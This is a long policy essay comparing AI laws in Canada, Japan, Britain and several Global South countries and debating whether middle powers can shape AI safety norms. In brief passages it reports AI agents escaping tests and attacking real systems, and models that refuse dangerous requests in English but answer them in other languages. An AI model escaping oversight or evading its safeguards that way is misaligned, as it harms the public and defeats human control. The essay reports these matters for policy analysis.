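Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had two serious weaknesses. It left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so companies and the public had to debate a law without knowing what it covered. It also gave enforcement to the industry minister, who was responsible for promoting the same companies. ChatGPT came out five months after the bill was introduced, and the government had to propose amendments for general-purpose systems, which the original text had not addressed. A parliamentary committee was still working through the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the session in January 2025, so it did not become law.

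No equivalent law has replaced AIDA. Canada has a 2023 voluntary code for advanced generative AI, a safety institute without enforcement powers, and plans for new privacy rules. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the code has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it. The expert did not expect a general AI law, citing the government's focus on commercialisation.

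Canada's plans for reporting AI harms are weaker than in 2022, when it proposed a duty to report them in AIDA. Schwab and colleagues found no such duty for general-purpose AI in current Canadian rules. AIDA might never have worked well against a frontier developer, because so much of it depended on regulations that nobody had written, but it would have given a regulator a starting point.

### Japan: guidance that companies obey

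Japan passed a deliberately light AI law in May 2025. The Act set up an AI headquarters under the prime minister, required the government to write a national plan, and gave companies a general duty to cooperate. Officials can investigate harmful uses of AI and advise the companies involved, but the Act has no fines. Its main purpose is to promote research and adoption. A search that Schwab and colleagues finished in July 2026, almost eleven months after the Act took full effect, found no binding Japanese law aimed at general-purpose AI.

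A Japanese expert warned against concluding that companies can do as they like. The expert said companies in Japan take ministry guidance to mean "obey", and cited government guidance on screening telecoms suppliers for security risks. The guidance didn't name its target, but everyone understood which supplier it meant.

Government purchasing gives this guidance practical force. Under a 2026 guideline, ministries that buy generative AI must use safety check sheets, verify the system before release, and check it again after a major model update. A supplier that fails these checks can lose the contract, even though it has broken no law.

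This is a good reason not to dismiss soft law in general, but the evidence is one expert's account, and soft law probably works best on companies that need the ministry's goodwill. A frontier developer with customers all over the world has less to lose by displeasing the ministry than a Tokyo software company that sells mainly to the state, unless the Japanese government becomes a very large customer.

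### Britain: from a frontier bill to a cyber clause

Britain has promised more on frontier AI than either Canada or Japan. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Labour won, and the new government's King's Speech that July repeated the aim in softer language. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* noted in September 2026 that no bill had yet appeared.

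Schwab and colleagues count twelve binding provisions in British law that touch on general-purpose AI, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. None of them places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

The government instead relied on cooperation. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was the only country outside the US with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. He did not rule out legislation if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

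Pressure for a law grew after AI agents from American companies broke out of tests and attacked real systems. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that could far exceed human abilities and escape human control. The bill had no government support and little chance of passing. Parliament's human rights committee also called for a new AI bill.

Narayan replied at the party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the infrastructure to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, considers this an overstatement. Training on unlicensed material can lead to a civil lawsuit from the copyright owner but is unlikely to be a crime. Even if Narayan were right about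 the law, his argument would be irrelevant to most of the danger, because a model trained in California can be used to attack a British hospital.

On 12 October the UK's AI minister took a different tone, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary" in a speech at Imperial College London, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He proposed using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords, to protect essential services from AI. The changes would include "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

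The official press release was more cautious. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes measures that the government would "explore" and work through with Parliament and technical experts. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained to ITPro that the announcement contained "no obligation on AI developers". She pointed out that a reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as a hospital or power company. The government would then learn of an attack but might not learn what the developer had known beforehand.

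A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. The details will depend on secondary legislation and a consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Commentators disagree about what the clause would do. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) claims that the clause would allow the government to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Jack Miller's *Cyber security* describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and says organisations would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Both are opinion pieces, and Miller works for a company that monitors AI agents and would benefit from stricter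 rules. Miller also reports that when an MP asked in the Commons for an example of an incident the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her with an answer.

MPs considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Six days earlier, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had listed ten gaps in Britain's protections. It reported that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI, that the government had no statutory right to examine models and no power to halt a release, and that incident reporting was not mandatory. Some peers had tried to fill part of this gap, including Lord Tarassenko, who proposed amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

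Britain has therefore moved towards incident reporting but does not yet require frontier developers to report anything. The clause could matter a great deal if the secondary legislation covers developers and near misses. If it covers only essential services in Britain, the result will be a useful cybersecurity law that delivers only a very small part of what Labour promised in 2024.

### Demanding drafts in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile

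Some of the strictest proposals come from countries with much smaller AI industries. Bills in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile would require AI providers to assess systemic risks and evaluate what they build, according to Schwab and colleagues. None had become law by the end of July 2026.

Kenya's February 2026 bill would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. A regulator would accredit the auditors who check AI systems, so companies couldn't simply choose a friendly one. Nigeria's Digital Economy Bill takes a similar approach to auditors and would require a minister to report every year on compliance. Neither Nigeria's bill nor Chile's includes a duty to report serious incidents.

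Brazil's AI bill includes a duty to report incidents, though it leaves the deadline to sector regulators. The 2023 bill has been in the legislature for more than three years. Brazil has been quicker to bind its own courts. Under a 2025 resolution from the National Council of Justice, courts must report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours, and failure to report can lead to corrective orders. The council governs the courts, so it could impose this rule without the cooperation of AI companies in California. The duty is one of only three in the study with both a deadline and a consequence for not reporting.

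Chile's AI bill appears to have stalled. One Chilean expert described the government's text as closely modelled on the EU's AI Act and recalled that universities, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill.

Schwab and colleagues ask whether countries with weaker AI industries are more willing to regulate. The pattern suggests they may be, since a country with few AI companies has fewer local businesses to object. But the comparison is between bills in some countries and finished policy in others. Canada would have looked just as ambitious in 2023, when AIDA was still before Parliament. A government can easily draft a demanding bill, and opposition tends to form when the bill might pass.

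### Why so little of it is law

A lack of expertise plausibly explains why some countries leave safety undefined. Regulators who have never tested a model will struggle to define a safe one, and Schwab and colleagues found that most provisions on safety testing set no threshold or standard for passing. It does not explain Britain's case well, since the government's testing body is one of the strongest in the world but has no power over developers. The Commons committee put missing definitions of acceptable harm at the top of its list of gaps. Hiring more engineers will not fill that gap, because ministers and Parliament have to decide what harm is acceptable.

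Governments also have principled reasons to prefer flexible rules. AI changes faster than most parliaments can legislate, and a law written for one generation of models may not suit the next, as Canada found when ChatGPT appeared. British ministers argue that regulating AI by its use lets existing regulators deal with the risks they know best. There is evidence from outside Japan that flexible rules can influence companies. Chile's consumer agency recommended that companies be open about AI. Companies initially resisted, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. In the United Arab Emirates, banks follow the central bank's guidance on AI because they could lose their licences if they ignored it.

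India gives a different reason for avoiding penalties. Its guidelines propose a national database where people could report AI incidents without threat of punishment, because people who fear a fine may hide their mistakes. This is a good argument, especially for near misses, where early warning matters more than blame. But a government can require companies to report incidents without punishing them for those incidents.

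The flexible approach depends on an existing relationship that gives companies a reason to follow guidance, such as a bank's need to keep its licence or a Japanese supplier's wish to win its next contract. Most frontier developers do not need a licence from the Canadian or British government to train a model, so guidance alone gives them little reason to change how they do it.

Fear of losing investment fits the Canadian and British cases better. The Canadian expert directly blamed the priority given to commercialisation, and the British government wants the country to be Europe's leading destination for AI investment. The Atlantic Council describes a broader shift in priority among American allies from new regulation to economic growth. The Council has reason to welcome that shift, since its brief is part of a project to strengthen US leadership in AI, but the shift also appears in the countries'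 own budgets and strategies.

Fear of losing investment cannot fully explain why some countries lack binding AI laws, because South Korea has a substantial AI industry and passed one anyway. That fear may also be exaggerated. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agrees with Canada's strategy that adoption depends on trust, and adds that Britain could earn money by selling AI testing and assurance abroad. Neither claim is certain, but a minister who wants growth could reasonably support an incident-reporting law.

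American pressure came too late to explain much of the early record. Canada's AIDA spent two and a half years in Parliament and died two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. By then, Britain's Labour government had gone six months without introducing its frontier AI bill. Pressure from Washington better explains why governments have been slow to try again, although the public evidence is mostly about access to models, not legislation.

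In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's institute until the US government had tested them. The institute confirmed that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. About a month earlier, Narayan had described Britain's access as almost complete. By 12 October the institute was testing the latest models again, after talks in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland.

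A British law requiring access might not have prevented the interruption, since companies would probably have worried more about the White House than about a regulator in London. But unlike the voluntary agreements, it would have given them a legal reason to refuse the request.

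## The case that mid-sized countries can shape safety norms

When the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain's testers in September 2026, Britain had only voluntary agreements to rely on. People who think mid-sized countries can shape safety norms believe these countries could put themselves in a much stronger position. A country with a valuable market could set conditions that developers end up meeting everywhere. A trusted country could offer tests and neutral ground that rival powers won't provide for each other. Countries that are weak alone could pool their markets, researchers and computers.

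Eileen Donahoe, a former US special envoy for digital freedom, combined these arguments when she moderated a panel at the Delhi AI summit in February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), she said that existing rules differ between countries and bind developers too weakly to change the incentives of those who build and fund frontier AI. She thought middle powers and developing countries could change those incentives through pooled resources, market leverage, "normative influence" and new kinds of regulation. She said "leading from the middle" might be more powerful than people had expected.

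### Carney's speech and its use in AI debates

Much of the current interest in middle powers goes back to Carney's speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, best known for the line "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu" (Carney, 2026, *Davos 2026*). He argued that great powers now use tariffs, finance and supply chains to coerce other countries. In his view, a country that negotiates alone with a much stronger one has to accept what it is offered, while other countries compete to be more accommodating. Becoming self-sufficient is expensive, he said, and a world of such "fortresses" would be poorer. He proposed that countries share the cost through "variable geometry", forming a different coalition for each problem among those with enough in common to act.

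Carney devoted one sentence to AI, apart from mentioning it in a list of investments. In that sentence, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the companies that run the largest data centres). He did not mention AI safety.

Others made that connection. William Hague, a former British foreign secretary, quotes the speech to argue that middle powers must now sustain international cooperation, including through the shocks of new technology (Hague, 2026). Alex Capri argues in Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* that the US and China have chosen self-interest over cooperation on AI safety, leaving middle powers to build safety frameworks.

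In June 2026, Yoshua Bengio spoke by video to a meeting in Ottawa about the International AI Safety Report, a yearly review that he oversees and more than 100 experts write. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, he warned that Canada could lose a lot if others used advanced AI unsafely or used it to dominate Canada economically. He urged Canada and its allies to help shape "a safer trajectory in AI for the whole world". A policy adviser at the meeting said "nothing would happen" if Carney alone called for a pause in AI development, so Canada needed to build a coalition first.

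Avoiding coercion and making AI safer are different goals. A group of countries could bargain together for cheaper and more reliable access to American models, which would address Carney's worry at Davos without making the models any safer. Anyone arguing that these countries can influence safety therefore has to explain why a developer would change what it builds.

### A market that developers want

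The argument from rules relies on the "Brussels Effect", which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named in 2012. EU rules often spread beyond the EU without a treaty because companies find it cheaper or simpler to follow them everywhere than to run two systems. Her account, adapted to AI, has four premises.

1. The market is valuable enough that developers would rather meet its conditions than leave.
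2. The government can write a rule stricter than those elsewhere and check that companies obey it.
3. Companies can't escape the rule by moving. A rule about sales meets this condition because the customers stay where they are, but a rule about laboratories may not.
4. Following the rule everywhere costs less than making a separate version for one market.

Phone chargers show how one market's rules can change products elsewhere. In 2022 the EU passed a law requiring new phones sold there to charge through a USB-C port by the end of 2024. Apple had used its own connector on the iPhone for about a decade, but it switched to USB-C worldwide in September 2023. Making a different iPhone for Europe would have been expensive and inconvenient.

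Rules that require testing AI models could spread further than rules about what a chatbot may say. The best reason to think so is that testing rules are harder to confine to one market. A company can make a chatbot refuse a question in Paris and answer it in Texas at almost no cost, but the developer trains the underlying model once, at great expense, and then uses it in products all over the world. If a European audit found that a model gave useful help with a biological weapon, the developer would know that the model had the same problem everywhere else it was sold. If it fixed only the European version, it would have to explain that choice to American customers, and perhaps to American courts.

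Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr want to apply this mechanism to a much larger market than the EU. Under their proposal, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises, countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members would require safety testing before release and independent audits for access to their combined markets. They would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system. A developer could give up the Brazilian market much more easily than all of these markets together, so the larger market strengthens the first premise. But it makes the second harder to satisfy, because every government has to agree on the same test and enforce it.

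The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent for using trade in this way. Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed international limits on the chemicals in the early 1980s, and Canada hosted the final negotiations. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, so those countries lost customers. China joined in 1991, after richer members had agreed to help developing countries with the costs. Every country eventually joined.

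The US, however, supported strong limits well before the treaty was signed. It had banned most uses of the chemicals in spray cans in 1978, and DuPont, the largest American producer, backed international limits in 1986. Much of the resistance came from Europe, where several governments wanted to protect their producers. Mid-sized states helped start the process and hosted it, but they had the support of a superpower. Advocates of AI safety norms would not have that support, at least while the American government opposes international regulation.

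### Tests and neutral ground

Most countries' markets are too small for a developer to mind losing. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, told the Delhi panel that small states rely on technology from abroad and "don't always get to set the rules". She still thought they could help turn science into policies that work. She compared this to airports, where Singapore had to work out, rather than guess, how long an aircraft should wait to take off after an A380, whose engines create a dangerous blast. A country that answers similar questions about AI has something to offer even if it makes no frontier models.

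Expertise gives a country influence when someone with power needs an answer and can't get a trustworthy one elsewhere. This is clearest when governments distrust each other, which is why Tran expects technological swing states such as Singapore to act as go-betweens for the US and China. Both governments would have to trust the competence and discretion of whoever does the testing.

Nuclear test monitoring is a close precedent. In 1976, on a Swedish proposal, governments set up a group of scientific experts to study how a worldwide network of seismometers could detect underground explosions. Countries on both sides of the Cold War took part. The group spent two decades working out how to exchange and compare the measurements, and its work became part of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The US and China signed the treaty but have not ratified it,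 and it is still not in force. The monitoring network operates anyway and has detected all of North Korea's declared tests.

Seismologists had one large advantage over AI testers, because an explosion in one country shakes the ground in another. AI testers can't detect a dangerous ability in an unreleased model from outside, so they need the developer's permission or a law that compels access. The developer's government also has to tolerate the testing, and someone has to be willing to act on a bad result.

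Several governments are trying to use their expertise to gain influence. In September 2026 Solomon spoke with other G7 ministers about Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board, which would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Carney, who chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018, wants to model the new board on it. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 after the banking crisis. Its members agree on standards, write them into their own laws, and review each other's progress, but the board cannot legally force them to do so.

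The comparison with the Financial Stability Board supports the idea that a body without legal powers can influence national rules. But the US and China both belong to that board, so the comparison provides little evidence of what mid-sized countries could do without them. On 3 December Solomon called Canada's proposed board urgent but did not say whether anyone had agreed to set it up, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

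Britain already has AI testers at its AI Security Institute. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has asked the institute to develop international standards with industry and is offering its expertise to other countries, according to *كندا*, an Arabic-language news report published by El Balad in December 2026. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) sees the UK's G20 presidency as a chance to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but adds that Britain needs US and Chinese support.

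A country can also sell its expertise. Open Canada's *Canada Can Become Critical to the World* suggests that Canada could become a trusted test bed for governments and banks that want independent proof that an AI system does what its maker claims. If enough large customers insisted on a Canadian test, developers would have a commercial reason to pass it, even without diplomatic pressure. However, banks may care more about whether a system is reliable than about whether it could help someone make biological weapons.

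The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, provides a different kind of neutral ground. Mathias Cormann, its secretary-general, told the Delhi panel that 25 organisations in nine countries had filed reports on how they manage AI risks. They filed them under a code of conduct that grew out of Japan's G7 presidency in 2023. Cormann wants companies to share failures and near misses too. In time, the reporting system could become an international response centre that passes warnings between laboratories and governments without punishing companies that report in good faith.

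Some people who build frontier models may welcome outside help. One policy advocate at the Ottawa meeting said employees of leading American developers were "very concerned" about the speed of progress and wanted middle powers to step in. The account is anonymous and second-hand, and employees don't control their companies. But if it is accurate, foreign testers would have allies inside the laboratories, which could matter a lot where developers can choose whether to grant access.

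### Pooling markets, talent and computing power

Solomon made Canada's case for coalitions in October 2026 at Chatham House's London event *Sovereignty is not solitude* (2026). According to Chatham House's later summary of his speech, he called for like-minded countries to work together to build and govern AI. The main idea was that a country can keep more control over its technology by choosing whom it depends on than by trying to depend on nobody.

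Canada and Britain took a small step in this direction on 13 October, during Solomon's visit, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The agreement, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), commits them to work on compatible security standards, share sensitive information through the Five Eyes intelligence network, and regularly discuss new capabilities and ways of testing models. They will also explore exchanging staff and coordinating evaluations. This could improve both countries' testing, but it doesn't require developers to submit models for testing.

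The most developed proposal for a larger coalition is ECFR's "club" of AI middle powers. The EU would start it, with Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea as likely partners. Members would fund joint research into new and possibly cheaper ways of building advanced AI. They would also share their supercomputers. A Canadian laboratory, for example, could use a large European site in return for money and access to Canadian machines. Members would also offer their technology to poorer countries that now have to choose between American and Chinese products.

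Safety is not one of the club's main purposes, and ECFR expects cooperation on governance to come later, if at all. The hope is that countries with their own AI will have a stronger position when the rules are negotiated. This is plausible, since a government that can do without a supplier can ask for more. But a club that built frontier models would be another competitor in the race, and its members might become less willing to slow down.

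Anirudh Suri, an Indian investor, explains the bargaining more fully in Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*. In his example, India would contribute talent and startups, France low-carbon computing power, and Japan precision hardware. If the US restricted access to its chips or models, the group could threaten to switch to other chip designs and to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It could also require foreign companies to meet its safety standards before entering its market. The threat to switch may give the group leverage over safety, but carrying it out could make AI less safe, because users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

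A coalition could also use its members' exports as leverage. Every manufacturer of the most advanced chips needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML can currently make. Forethought, a research organisation, describes a "chips for frontier access" deal in which middle powers keep supplying the US with advanced chips and the US keeps giving them access to frontier AI. In principle, the suppliers could also ask for safety tests. Only a few countries have anything so valuable to withhold, so this kind of coalition could be small.

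Some who favour pooling expect less from it. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues for partnerships between countries with complementary strengths and treats full independence as unattainable. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* calls collective effort "crucial" but argues that it should stay modest and aim to preserve countries' options and bargaining power. A larger group has more influence, but the essay *Middle powers in AI governance* warns that wide participation can produce plans too ambitious for the superpowers to accept.

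### What earlier coalitions achieved

Suri's precedents are Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory. In both cases, European countries shared costs that none could easily bear alone. Airbus broke the American hold on the market for large airliners, but it didn't deliver more of them than Boeing until 2003. AI developers release new models several times a year, so a coalition that needed thirty years would be far too late. CERN is more encouraging in one respect, because many American physicists joined the work on its collider after the US Congress cancelled an even larger one in 1993. This suggests that a good enough shared facility can attract a superpower's scientists.

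The landmine treaty is a better precedent for AI safety because its supporters wanted to stop something dangerous. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, surprised other governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a complete ban. Austria prepared the draft, Norway hosted the decisive negotiations, and an international network of campaigners pressured governments. The treaty's supporters worked outside the UN's disarmament conference, where a single country could block an agreement, and refused the exceptions the US wanted, including one for Korea. In December 1997, 122 countries signed.

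The US, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but it still led to the destruction of tens of millions of stockpiled mines. Members can also leave when they feel threatened, as Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland did after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Less than a year after leaving, Finland helped lead the September 2026 call to control frontier AI.

These coalitions could move quickly once governments had a clear goal. A former OECD chief of staff makes the same point in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. The article cites the International Energy Agency, which governments founded after the 1970s oil shock, and the Financial Action Task Force, which they set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Both are good evidence that new institutions need not take decades. But the US helped found both, and the same author describes how the global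 minimum corporate tax broke down after the US pulled out in 2025.

### The premises that matter most

The three arguments don't all have to succeed. If European testing rules changed how companies trained their models, it would matter less whether Canada's board ever opened. But each argument depends on a premise that could easily be false.

The argument that mid-sized countries can shape safety norms through their rules assumes that developers need access to those countries' markets more than the countries need the developers' models. But frontier AI might become so useful that governments drop their conditions to avoid going without it. A company could also release its best model at home first and make other countries wait.

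The argument from expertise depends on testers having access to models and on their results reaching someone who can delay a release. Even skilled testers can do little if a developer, or the US or Chinese government, denies them access.

A coalition has to hold together when one member gets a better private offer. Suri accepts that middle powers often have reason to make separate deals, as they did over American tariffs. Carney's record is mixed. When the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition on AI risks at the G7 summit in June 2026, he reportedly agreed that the US could lead it. In October, Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* called the response to his Davos speech "distinctly patchy" and noted that countries such as Brazil, South Africa and India were not sure who had appointed Canada to lead.

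All three arguments also assume that governments would use their influence to make AI safer. A minister who can win one concession from an American developer could ask for a safety test, a data centre, a discount or earlier access to the next model. Most of the strategies and budgets described so far suggest that the minister would choose one of the last three. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht thinks safety advocates should start from such national interests instead of global governance.

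## The case that they cannot, and should put national needs first

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks safety advocates should help ministers get the best deal for their own countries, even if that deal contains no safety test. In a January 2026 essay, he criticises organisations that have lobbied for frontier AI laws in the EU and Britain, urged smaller governments to put pressure on Washington and Beijing, or sought signatures for a treaty. According to Leicht, these campaigns all use other countries to try to change how American and Chinese companies build AI, and he thinks this approach no longer works and does harm.

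### Why foreign rules might have stopped working

Leicht thinks a government can best use its market to change foreign products when few politicians are watching. Mid-level officials negotiate the details, companies get used to complying, and the law is hard to remove by the time anyone important objects. He suggests that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, succeeded this way. But foreign governments learn from experience, so each new law of this kind meets opposition earlier.

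AI now gets far too much attention for this to work. Governments see it as vital to their economies and security, and the US administration watches for foreign rules that bind American companies, so European governments have to consider the risk of US retaliation. Leicht doesn't expect this to change much under a Democratic president, since no president would be keen to have Europe regulate American AI companies.

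He concludes that the US will not let another country decide how American companies develop AI. He considers the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice an effective tool, but doubts that the EU would enforce it if doing so seriously inconvenienced an American developer. He is more dismissive of a campaign for the United Nations to set "red lines" for AI, and suspects that most powerful people in the field have never heard of it.

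Leicht praises a plan by the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI for its honesty about what middle powers would have to do to force the US to change course, including threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. Leicht thinks this shows why the approach is hopeless, because every member of such a coalition would gain a lot by leaving it. But the plan is meant to stop companies from building superintelligence, which the US may regard as a vital interest. A developer could report a serious accident to a foreign regulator with very little burden, and nobody would need to threaten sabotage to make that happen. Leicht's argument is much stronger against a global ban than against modest duties like this.

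### How trying could backfire

Leicht also thinks these campaigns damage safety work in the US, where opponents of a safety law can call it "European-style". Organisations that openly say they want to constrain the US from abroad make that accusation easier.

The campaigns ask a government to use its scarce bargaining power for the benefit of the whole world. Some safety advocates have also been reluctant to support new European data centres and frontier models, because these might add another competitor to the AI race. A minister who wants a domestic AI industry could reasonably conclude that these advocates are not on the country's side, and stop listening to them about anything else.

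The essay offers little evidence for the American half of this claim. It cites no US bill that failed because of its association with Europe. California passed Senate Bill 53 soon after the EU's Code of Practice came out, so the association did not prevent passage there. Congress may be more hostile. The half about lost credibility at home is easier to believe, because most national strategies put growth far ahead of safety.

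### What Leicht would do instead

Leicht wants safety advocates to work on resilience, meaning a country's ability to withstand the misuse of AI. Rich countries with unprepared governments may be especially attractive targets for criminals and terrorists. A government that can't control a model has to strengthen its defences, for instance by securing hospital computers or detecting new diseases earlier. European countries are already rearming, and that spending could fund this work if advocates present it as national security.

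Leicht's second priority is economic security. If American AI replaces American workers, the US government can tax the companies that profit and help the people who lose their jobs. A country that imports its AI could lose both the jobs and the tax revenue. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Leicht proposed that governments offer to host large data centres in return for access to the same models as American businesses, at the same time. He also wants them to screen foreign takeovers of advanced manufacturers, whose factories and data could become much more valuable as AI improves.

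Leicht thinks few governments are giving such questions enough attention. His earlier essay *The Awareness Gap* describes the muted response to a Biden administration rule that sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips. The rule put India in the second tier and split EU members between tiers, which threatened their plans for large data centres, yet their top politicians paid it little attention. The Trump administration later withdrew it. Leicht credits only the United Arab Emirates with understanding the stakes and negotiating accordingly.

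Judging by its budgets, Canada already puts national needs first. Leicht's advice is mainly for safety advocates and their funders. He believes better national strategies would themselves reduce AI risk, even if they made governments less interested in regulating frontier developers. A country that expects AI to ruin it might start a conflict, or cut off its part of the chip supply chain in desperation.

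### Can't, or shouldn't?

Even if mid-sized countries can't change how frontier AI is built, it doesn't follow that they shouldn't try, because an attempt that will probably fail can still be worthwhile if the stakes are high enough. Suppose a campaign has a 2% chance of making developers hold back dangerous models. If failure costs only a few salaries, the campaign might be well worth trying. But if it also lowers the chance of an equally good American law by three percentage points, it does more harm than good. The case against trying therefore depends heavily on the backlash in the US, for which Leicht's evidence is weakest.

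Someone could also believe that mid-sized countries can shape international norms but should still put national needs first. For example, they might think the EU could force developers to test their models but still want Portugal's few AI security experts to protect Portuguese hospitals, because nobody else will do it.

It is hard to say how much resilience work and international campaigns compete. Leicht argues that the safety movement has too little money and too few capable people to do both well, but some talent may be going unused. *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was written by a Canadian who had struggled to see any way to contribute except by getting a job at an American organisation, and who found Leicht's essay eye-opening. People like this could do resilience work without taking anyone away from international campaigns.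 Leicht himself wants some organisations to continue with the global approach, partly so that newer ones can publicly disagree with them.

### Enough capacity to keep a choice

One can argue for putting national needs first and still accept that regulation influences foreign companies. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. But in a September 2026 paper, it argues that regulation without any domestic capability amounts to "dependence management". A country that relies completely on American or Chinese AI has few options if the supplier changes the terms.

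The paper proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries share the parts of AI that need scale, such as computing power, testing and large training runs, while each controls how it uses the results. They would concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and railways. Buyers in these areas care who controls a system and whose laws apply to it, so a cheaper Chinese product would not automatically win.

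Governments could support this as customers. Public bodies in the EU buy around €2 trillion of goods, services and construction a year, compared with up to €10 billion of public money available for the EU's largest AI computing sites. Brookings proposes that European, Japanese and South Korean governments commit part of their spending in certain areas to one another's suppliers. The proposal's aim is industrial, but the same contracts could include safety conditions, as purchasing rules for Japanese ministries already do. Suppliers that wanted the business would then have a reason to pass the tests, and foreign governments would find it harder to object to a customer's requirements than to a law.

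Brookings acknowledges that a serious effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European programmes could plausibly supply tens of billions. Noetra, the Japanese industrial AI project that the paper suggests as a starting point, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would still depend on American export policy.

The US might also object to the coalition. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains that includes Japan, South Korea and the EU. According to Brookings, the draft tells countries that they can't combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a coalition of American allies. The department may never send the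 letter, but if it did, members would have to consider whether a safety body such as Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board counted as a conflicting initiative.

### Whose priorities become norms

Both Leicht and Brookings focus mostly on rich countries. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, look at the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that economic and racial inequality have marginalized. They argue that the US, Europe and a few large companies write most of the norms and expect everyone else to follow them. Even if Canada or Britain gained more influence over AI safety, Kenya might still have none.

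One of their examples is the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in the negotiations, but by July 2025 no Global Majority country had signed the convention. This shows that taking part in negotiations isn't enough to produce a norm that everyone shares. It doesn't prove that the other negotiators ignored these five countries, since governments have many reasons not to sign a treaty.

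Okolo and Raji also report concerns that EU rules fit badly in countries with different economies, social norms and powers of enforcement. A country that copies the EU's AI Act may be unable to apply it if its regulator has few staff. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy has its own list of risks, including environmental damage, unemployment and the loss of African knowledge and cultural identity. Mining and oil companies have polluted parts of the continent, so the strategy's emphasis on electronic waste and data centres' water use is understandable.

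These priorities don't always match those of people who worry mainly about catastrophic risks. When Brookings (2025) launched a project on AI safety and the Global Majority, Okolo said discussions of safety tend to favour Western perspectives and technical risks over wider harm to society. A broader agenda might win more support, but it could leave less time for questions such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

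The two agendas overlap more than this suggests. At the launch of a research network described in Digital Watch Observatory's *Towards a Safer South*, an Indian official said that developers evaluate most models only in English, even when people will use them in other languages. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Hausa, anyone with translation software can get the answer. Nigerian testers could find that fault sooner than testers in California, and fixing it would protect people everywhere.

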